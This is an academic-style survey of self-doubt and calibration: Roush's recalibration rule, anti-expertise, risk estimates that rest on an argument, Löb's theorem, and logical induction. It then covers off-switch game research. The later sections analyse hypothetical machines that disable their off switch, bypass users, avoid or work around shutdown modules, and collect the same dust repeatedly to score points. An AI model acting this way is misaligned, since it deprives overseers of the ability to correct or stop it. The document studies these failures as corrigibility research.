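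Much of the dispute is about whether a rule of reasoning must be one the agent can follow. Ye's *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* takes a case from Elga. In one version, pilots short of oxygen reach the correct conclusion only half the time. Suppose 100 of them each conclude that they can make it to Hawaii. If they all trust their calculations, 50 will run out of fuel. They would do better to follow the rule "fly on if your calculation is correct", but a pilot who could tell whether it was correct would not need the rule. Titelbaum may be right about which conclusion the fuel readings support, but a pilot deciding whether to fly on needs to know how likely her own conclusion is to be right, and she can't know that without the higher-order evidence.

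In *Misleading Higher-Order Evidence, Conflicting Ideals, and Defeasible Logic*, Knoks develops a compromise in which both sides describe real ideals of rationality, but these ideals sometimes conflict and neither is a strict requirement.

### Recalibrating

Roush's rule tells the witness how far to move. If $P$ is her credence and $PR$ is objective probability, then

$$P\big(q \mid P(q) = x \ \text{and}\ PR(q \mid P(q) = x) = y\big) = y.$$

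If the witness learns that claims like $q$ are true with probability $y$ when she believes them to degree $x$, she should believe $q$ to degree $y$. Roush derives this from the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that credences should match known objective chances. The witness is 95% sure that John did it, but when she is 95% sure, the chance that she is right is 70%. The chance that John did it is therefore 70%, so her credence should be 0.70.

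| Credence before | How often such witnesses are right | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 65% | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 55% | 0.55 |

With these invented figures, the last witness was underconfident, so her credence goes up. What she saw still matters under this rule, because it determines which row applies to her. The rule applies equally to other people's beliefs. If Alice is 90% sure of something, but is right only half the time when she is that sure, a listener with no other evidence should be 50% sure of it.

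The rule doesn't determine how confident the friends should be in each answer about the restaurant bill if they know only that each of them is usually right, because $43 and $45 can't both be more than 50% likely. They also need to know how often each was right when they disagreed in the past. In Christensen's version of the story, they were right equally often in those cases, so each friend should end up about equally confident in the two answers.

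### How long a doubt can last

Roush holds that a witness who accepts the 70% figure but hasn't yet revised her belief breaks no rule of probability, provided she is slightly unsure of her own credence. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, gives a calculation that limits this defence. A walker's credence in sun tomorrow is 0.8, and she is 90% sure that her credence is 0.8. She suspects she is too optimistic, so she thinks that if her credence is 0.8, the chance of sun is only 0.6. To be coherent, her credence in sun must be between $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and $0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64$, so she can't keep it at 0.8.

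The same applies to the witness. She can coherently hold 0.95 before she hears the 70% figure, while she thinks it unlikely that she is so unreliable, and 0.70 afterwards. She can't coherently accept the figure, apply it to John and stay at 0.95.

A person can more easily distrust a credence that she doubts she has. Christensen imagines psychologists reporting that most people have a credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. Someone could reply that even if she had that credence, her chance of being the Messiah would be below one in a million. Her reply is coherent because she doubts that she has the credence.

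### Believing that most of one's beliefs are false

Egan and Elga's *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to give wrong answers. Anyone can coherently believe that a colleague is anti-reliable, but the same belief about one's own present opinions is hard to hold coherently.

Suppose a geologist holds 100 opinions, each with a credence of 0.9, and knows this. Coherence requires her to expect 10 of them to be false. Her credence that at least 50 are false can then be at most 20%, however the opinions are related, because a higher credence would require her to expect more than $0.2 \times 50 = 10$ false ones. Egan and Elga prove limits of this kind for accuracy measured by the Brier score.

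In their example, Professor X learns from the records that Professor Z's beliefs about geology are very inaccurate, then finds out that she is Professor Z. They conclude that "she should do something about it" by changing her opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert. How she should change them depends on her record. If she has been right half the time when 90% sure, Roush's rule lowers each of these credences to 0.5, and if she has been right only 20% of the time, it lowers them to 0.2, which makes her 80% sure of the opposite.

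The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that if Professor X attributes the errors only to her past self, she has no reason to change her present views. But the news concerns the opinions she holds when it arrives. Before it arrives, she can coherently give some credence to the claim that most of them are false. The update that raises this credence also lowers her credence in each of the opinions it undermines, so by the time she accepts that most of them are false, she no longer holds them.

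An agent may learn something that it cannot accommodate by revising its beliefs. Christensen describes a neurologist wearing a device that makes people believe their brain is in a certain state exactly when it isn't. Whatever she concludes about her brain gives her a reason to conclude the opposite. In *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, Bommarito (2010) replies to Egan and Elga that real people, unlike ideal agents, sometimes become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts.

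### Doubts about doubts

If the witness should check her credence of 0.95, she should apparently also check the 0.70 that replaces it, and so on forever. David Hume argued in 1739 that such checks would eventually reduce any belief to nothing. But an estimate can be too low as well as too high. If the witness thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.80, her credence should stay at the average, 0.70.

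Roush replies that each check involves a different question and needs its own evidence. The first question is how often people are right when they are 95% sure. The second is how often they are right when they were 95% sure and then recalibrated to 70%. Fewer records are relevant to each new question, and Roush suspects that they often run out after the first step. The witness should then stop, because she has nothing new to update on. On this account, people who doubt themselves compulsively treat each question as a repeat of the last, so they overlook that they have no evidence to answer it.

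These replies stop the regress, but they rely on an unchecked method of correction. The witness uses averaging and updating to correct her memory, and she would need some other method to check those. She can doubt any part of her reasoning this way, but not all of it at once.

### Risk estimates that rest on an argument

A calculation can be wrong even if nobody has found the mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe $X$ only on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. The probability that matters is

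$$P(X) = P(X \mid \text{sound})\,P(\text{sound}) + P(X \mid \text{flawed})\,P(\text{flawed}).$$

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. Then

$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-6},$$

which is a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so a more reassuring calculation hardly helps. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below $10^{-40}$ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With $10^{-40}$ in place of $10^{-9}$, the answer is still about one in a million.

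A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in top journals. They also examine an analysis of an earlier collider, which put the risk of converting the Earth into "strange matter" below $2 \times 10^{-9}$ a year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give it a 0.3% chance of being flawed. It was flawed, because it counted the Earth's survival of natural particle collisions as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate was even lower, under $10^{-12}$, so a flawed argument for safety need not mean there is any danger.

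Ord and colleagues admit that the hardest number in the formula to estimate is the risk if the argument is flawed. If that risk is $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-3}$, the total is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, only twice the stated risk. A second, independent argument can reduce the total by the same amount. If it also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million.

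Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take the report's figure at face value. The estimate is then $0.9 \times 10^{-9} + 0.1 \times 10^{-6} \approx 10^{-7}$, still a hundred times the stated risk. They add that no argument can fully account for the possibility that it is flawed, because doing so requires a further argument about the first.

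### Why a formal system cannot endorse all its own proofs

Löb's theorem, which also underlies the five-and-ten problem, sets an exact limit of a similar kind in mathematical logic. It applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a system proves "if $P$ is provable in the system, then $P$", it also proves $P$. The theorem's proof uses a statement that refers to itself.

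1. Let $L$ be the statement "if $L$ is provable, then $P$". Systems of this kind can always construct one.
2. If $L$ is provable, so is the fact that it is provable. Together these yield $P$, so $P$ is provable too. The system can prove this whole step.
3. By assumption, the system proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$". Combined with step 2, this gives "if $L$ is provable, then $P$", which is $L$ itself.
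4. So $L$ is provable. The system can prove that as well, and $P$ follows.

Suppose a system endorses all its own proofs, meaning that it proves "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" for every statement $P$. When $P$ is "0 = 1", Löb's theorem implies that the system proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent. By the same theorem, a consistent system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$" only when it also proves $P$.

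An agent that acts only on proofs can rely on each proof it has checked, but it can't prove in advance that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true. A stronger system can prove this about a weaker one, but the stronger system has the same limit.

### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction, in which an agent has a high credence in its own reliability instead of a proof of it. A logical inductor is a program that gives every mathematical statement a credence and revises it as more proofs come in. Each credence works like the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. No trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently may make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited loss. For example, about one in ten of the known digits of pi is a 7. If the program kept pricing tickets on distant digits being 7 at 30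 cents, a trader could profit forever by selling them. So its credence has to settle near 0.10 for digits it hasn't had time to calculate.

Garrabrant and colleagues constructed such a program and proved that it comes to trust itself in several ways. It learns what its own credences are. Its present credence in a statement, conditional on its later credence being above 0.7, is at least about 0.7. It also becomes confident that the formal system it relies on has no contradictions in proofs up to lengths far too great for it to check. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the program only assigns these claims high credence and doesn't prove them.

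The program can even handle a statement like "my credence in this statement today is below 0.5", which is true exactly when the program doubts it. Its credence in the statement approaches 0.5 and varies so slightly around that value that no efficient trader can predict whether it will be above or below. The neurologist with the device could do something similar by keeping a credence close to 50%.

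Dawid's forecaster is guaranteed to be well calibrated only according to its own prior. The logical inductor's guarantees are stronger because they concern what is provable. But they hold only in the long run, so its credences may be badly wrong on any particular day. The program is also far too slow for practical use.

### Deciding without knowing one's own credences

People never learn their own credences exactly. As Isaacs and Levinstein observe, nobody can reliably feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. Standard decision theory uses an agent's actual credences, whether or not she knows them, so a bet about her own credence can come out as Jane's best choice even though she is certain to lose it. With the same credences, she could win or lose a bet on the rain itself.

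Isaacs and Levinstein propose that a rational agent never makes a choice that must turn out worse than the alternative, given her actual credences, utilities and options. Their "self-confident" rule meets this condition, but Christensen gives a reason to doubt that adopting it is necessary. A bookmaker who is sure to win bets against the agent knows something about her that she doesn't, and losing to someone better informed doesn't show that she is irrational. Still, an agent that can look up its credences, as a program might in its own memory, has no reason to ignore them.

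Despite its name, the self-confident rule can make an agent more cautious. Suppose the walker's credence in sun is 0.8, but she is now only 40% sure that her credence is 0.8. She still thinks the chance of sun is 0.6 if her credence is 0.8, and about 0.93 otherwise, so she is coherent. Under standard theory, she should value a ticket that pays $1 in sunny weather at 80 cents. Under the self-confident rule, which takes into account that her credence really is 0.8, she should value it at 60 cents, and this is the correct value if she is right that a credence of 0.8 is too optimistic.

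## Certainty about one's own values

A forecaster can check her credences against the weather, but it is less clear what evidence could show an agent that its values are wrong. Someone who prefers tea to coffee doesn't seem to be making a claim that evidence could refute. Philosophers therefore dispute whether an agent can be mistaken about its own values, and most formal theories of choice assume that it can't.

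### Why theories of choice take values as known

In standard decision theory, an agent's utilities describe its preferences, which economists often infer from its choices. On this view, the agent's own attitudes determine what it wants, so no fact outside the agent could make it wrong about its values.

Game theory usually makes the same assumption. In a sealed-bid auction for a painting, each bidder knows what the painting is worth to her but not what it is worth to the others. John Harsanyi showed in 1967 and 1968 how to analyse such games. In his method, chance first deals each player a "type", which fixes her payoffs and her information, and she sees only her own, as in a card game. The method also allows a player to be unsure of her own payoffs. Bidders for an oil field, for example, are unsure of theirs because they don't know how much oil it holds, but they still know that they want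 the money.

Leaving out doubt about values is often harmless. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that an agent unsure how good each result is can use its average estimate instead and behave exactly the same, as long as it can't learn more about its values.

One reply is that people misjudge what they want. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants missed most of the swaps and gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Isaacs and Levinstein's self-confident rule uses a person's actual utilities even if she misjudges them, so her attitudes still set the standard.

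Moral views are another difficulty. A slave owner in 1800 could know exactly what he wanted and be wrong about whether it was right. Philosophers who think that moral judgements only express attitudes deny that there is any fact he could be wrong about, but even they can accept that he might have changed his mind if he had known more about the lives of the people he owned.

The goal that designers write for a machine can differ from the one they intended. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each gram of dust it collects could tip the dust out and collect it again to earn more points. The designers made a mistake, but the robot isn't mistaken about its goal, which is to earn points. A machine can be wrong about its own values only if its goal refers to something it might not know, such as what its user wants.

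### Certainty about future values

People can also be too sure of what they will want later. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), describe someone who must miss the film on one of the next four Saturdays to write a report. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. On any given day, she gives a future loss half the weight of an immediate one.

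On the first Saturday, she would lose 3 by writing the report, while the loss from writing it next week seems to be half of 5, or 2.5, so she puts it off. If she is naive, meaning that she is certain her later self will stick to today's plan, she does the same every week, comparing 5 with 4 and then 8 with 6.5, until she misses the best film. A sophisticated planner is equally impatient but predicts her own impatience. On the second Saturday, she foresees that she would put the report off again on the third and miss the best film, which seems like a loss of 6.5. She therefore writes the report that day and loses 5.

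In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier looked for this mistake in the records of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. With the passes, they would have saved an average of about $600 each over their membership.

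Members who paid extra for the right to cancel every month were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a full year. A flat fee could be a sensible way for people to motivate themselves, because it makes each extra visit free, but that would not explain this difference. Both results make sense if people expect to exercise more, and to cancel more promptly, than they do. The records don't fully distinguish overconfidence about future self-control from overconfidence about future efficiency, and only the first is a mistake about what one will want.

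### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues designed a game in which a machine and its user get the same payoff, but only the user knows what it is. The machine has a plan worth $U$ to her, and it has three options. It can carry out the plan without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the machine off.

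If she always decides correctly, she allows the plan when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative. Waiting is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, and its advantage over the machine's best choice on its own is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. It is the value of a test, as in the tray example, and here the test is the user's decision.

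Suppose a household robot plans to throw out a pile of old papers. It is 90% sure that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 1 to its owner. Otherwise she needs them, and throwing them out is worth −5. Acting without asking is therefore worth $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ on average. If the robot asks first and waits for her answer, it gains 1 in the 90% of cases where she agrees and 0 in the rest, where she keeps the papers, so waiting is worth 0.9 on average.

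The result depends on the robot being able to learn about the papers from its owner's decision. If lightning switched the robot off one time in ten, regardless of what the papers were, the value of the plan would fall from 0.4 to 0.36, and the robot would have a reason to protect itself from lightning. A robot that is certain the papers are rubbish has nothing to learn from its owner. If she never errs, waiting is worth 1 to this robot, the same as acting, and if she sometimes errs, waiting is worth less.

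### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether the papers are rubbish or not. The table shows how high that probability can be before the robot does better by not asking.

| Robot's credence that the papers are rubbish | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she errs 2% of the time | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
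| 90% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 4.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.994 | 0.979 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.98 | 0% |

The more certain the robot is about its values, the less it takes for it to override its owner. Overriding a person is sometimes right, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They also find that too much doubt makes a robot less useful, because it can't tell which plans are worth proposing, and that this problem gets worse as the number of possible plans grows.

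The calculations for fallible people in *The Off-Switch Game* assume that the machine's beliefs follow a bell curve and that people err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, use Harsanyi's method to drop both assumptions. In their version, the plan's value and whether the user will choose well are both random, and the user sees the plan's value but the machine doesn't. The machine's best option depends on only five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the user decides correctly in each case.

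In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that a small rate of human error can be enough to stop a machine from deferring to people, even if it is still willing to learn from them. An assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, while asking first and doing what she says is worth 40.5 if her answers are reliable. If more than about 1.2% of them are misleading, because she mumbles or deceives herself, the assistant does better by booking without asking. It would still be willing to hear her answer, since free information can't hurt it, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever she said.

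One could object that such a machine is right not to defer if its beliefs are reasonable. Neth accepts this but points out that designers turned to the off-switch game because they couldn't write down the right goal. If the machine's deference depends on its prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which may be just as hard.

Neth adds that doubt about one's own reasoning can weaken deference. Exact updating takes too much computation for any realistic machine, and a machine that expects to update imperfectly can be better off not learning what its user wants, just as a hiker who knows she will believe any sign she reads can be better off not reading one.

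A person can also decide badly because she lacks information. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely.

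| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best choice is to agree only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average of 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy bypasses her half the time, even though they share the same goal and she reasons perfectly. Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

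### When the machine's model leaves out the true values

The off-switch game assumes that the machine gives some credence to the user's real values. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) simulated robots that broke this assumption. Each robot received a series of orders from a fallible person and used them to infer how much she cared about various features of the outcome. Robots whose models lacked some of the features she cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than a robot that followed every order. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Designers who are unsure which features matter should therefore include too many instead of too few.

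Milli and colleagues also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is too simple. The robot first obeys, say, ten orders. For each one, it infers the preferences that would best explain that order alone, then checks whether they would lead it to choose the same action. If the model has the right features, they nearly always would. If they often don't, the robot should keep obeying.

The test can't detect every fault. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as the same. It predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the test, and then performs the bad action every time.

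In Carey's main example, a machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the user knows which. One machine in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it calculates the −50 as +54. The faulty machine still can't tell which of the two values is the real one, but it calculates both as higher than 1, so it ignores a command to shut down. The user therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than the most she can gain.

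Engineers could program the machine to obey shutdown commands regardless of its goal, which would let the user earn 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will, if it can, avoid the situation in which the user could give the command. If the engineers give it a large reward for shutting down, machines without the fault shut down too. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that would work even if the rest of the program is wrong. He does not settle how to stop a machine from working around the module.

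### Deference after the machine has learned all it can

A machine that waits because it is unsure has less reason to wait as it learns. The household robot could disable its off switch, study its owner until it knows whether she needs the papers, and throw them out only if she doesn't. This plan is worth 0.9, as much as asking an owner who never errs and more than asking one who errs 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although in their game the user's decision is the machine's only source of information.

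The owner loses little if the robot's model contains the truth, because she gets the result she wanted. The danger comes from a machine whose model leaves it out. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of a machine that is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour, but unsure which colour that is. It might let them switch it off while it is unsure, but it would do better to ask them the colour and then resist. This objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The article also includes replies by Stuart Russell, one of the designers of the off-switch game, and Yudkowsky's answers.

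Russell replies that the machine could be so wrong only if its designers had given every other human goal a probability of zero, and that nobody should do that. If the prior left out the true values but included others that differed from them by 0.1%, people would probably still do far better than they could unaided. Continuing to observe is also an action, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should propose it and wait, as with any other plan.

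Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops learning when further evidence isn't worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. It can foresee that point and protect itself from shutdown beforehand. Yudkowsky also expects that any rule people can currently write for inferring their values would lead the machine to settle on values far from what they want. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needs to switch off, but people want an off switch in case the rule is imperfect.

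The article concludes that the disagreement is about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. A broad prior makes this less likely but may not prevent it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behaviour fits many combinations of values and mistakes. Someone who keeps smoking may value smoking, or may want to stop and fail. To tell which, a machine needs an assumption about how people err, and if that assumption is wrong, it will misjudge the smoker's values as the overconfident farmer misjudges her soil. Such a machine is still certain of its method for inferring values, even though it is unsure what the person's values are.

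### Recent proposals

Later work supports the basic result but shows its limits. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) analyses a version in which the person signals a preference and the machine estimates her utilities from the signal. If she is fallible, only an uncertain machine will keep its off switch. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe machines also need incomplete preferences, meaning they don't rank every pair of options. A machine with no preference between finishing a task and shutting down halfway would have no reason to give anything up to prevent a shutdown.

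*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies less on doubt. It proves that a machine will defer in a version of Garber and colleagues' game if it has a small set of utilities that put deferring to people and keeping the off switch working ahead of its task. The machine can then be certain of its values, provided its designers have specified deference correctly. That should be easier than specifying everything people want, but the designers could still make Carey's sign error.

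According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), technical solutions of this kind make machines perform considerably worse. Whether they are worth using depends on how much machines would resist shutdown without them, and the paper argues that the case for expecting dangerous resistance needs more support.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to maximizing expected utility. Blandfort and Pawar found that the models predict their own behavior poorly, so asking them what they value wouldn't settle the question.

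### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can change its own program could also change its values. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing from this ability, because it judges every change by its current values. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect.

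Their agent earns between 0 and 1 at each step and gives each step slightly less weight than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most it can earn is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Their formulas then give these limits on the loss:

| What is wrong | Example | Most the agent can lose, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Its utilities | Off by up to 0.01 a step | 2 |
| Its beliefs | Predictions off by up to 0.1 percentage points | 18 |
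| Its discounting | 0.9 instead of 0.99 | 87 |
| Its choices | Up to 1 worse than the best, at the start | 2.7 by step 100, everything by step 460 |

An agent with slightly wrong utilities might overrate one plan by 0.01 a step and underrate a better one by the same amount, so it can lose up to 0.02 a step, or 2 in total at the correct discount factor of 0.99. An agent that discounts too steeply can lose far more. If a good step is worth 1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values seven good steps followed by nothing at 5.2, and seven empty steps followed by good ones forever at 4.8, so it chooses the first. At the correct factor, the two options are worth 6.8 and 93.2.

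If only the agent's utilities, beliefs or discounting are wrong, the ability to rewrite itself doesn't add to these worst-case losses, and they don't grow over time. But if the agent makes errors in choosing, the loss it tolerates grows exponentially until the agent has lost everything it can lose. A loss at step 100 counts for only 37% as much when judged from the start, so an agent that initially tolerates a loss of 1 may accept a change to its program that amounts to a loss of 2.7 by step 100. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that real agents would do so badly.

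The paper leaves open whether an agent that knew it chose imperfectly would be more reluctant to rewrite itself, since it could make the same errors when deciding whether to do so. Its model also gives people no way to correct the agent. An agent that chose perfectly but had slightly wrong values would not drift further from the right ones, but it would have no reason to move closer either, because it would judge any correction by the values it already had.
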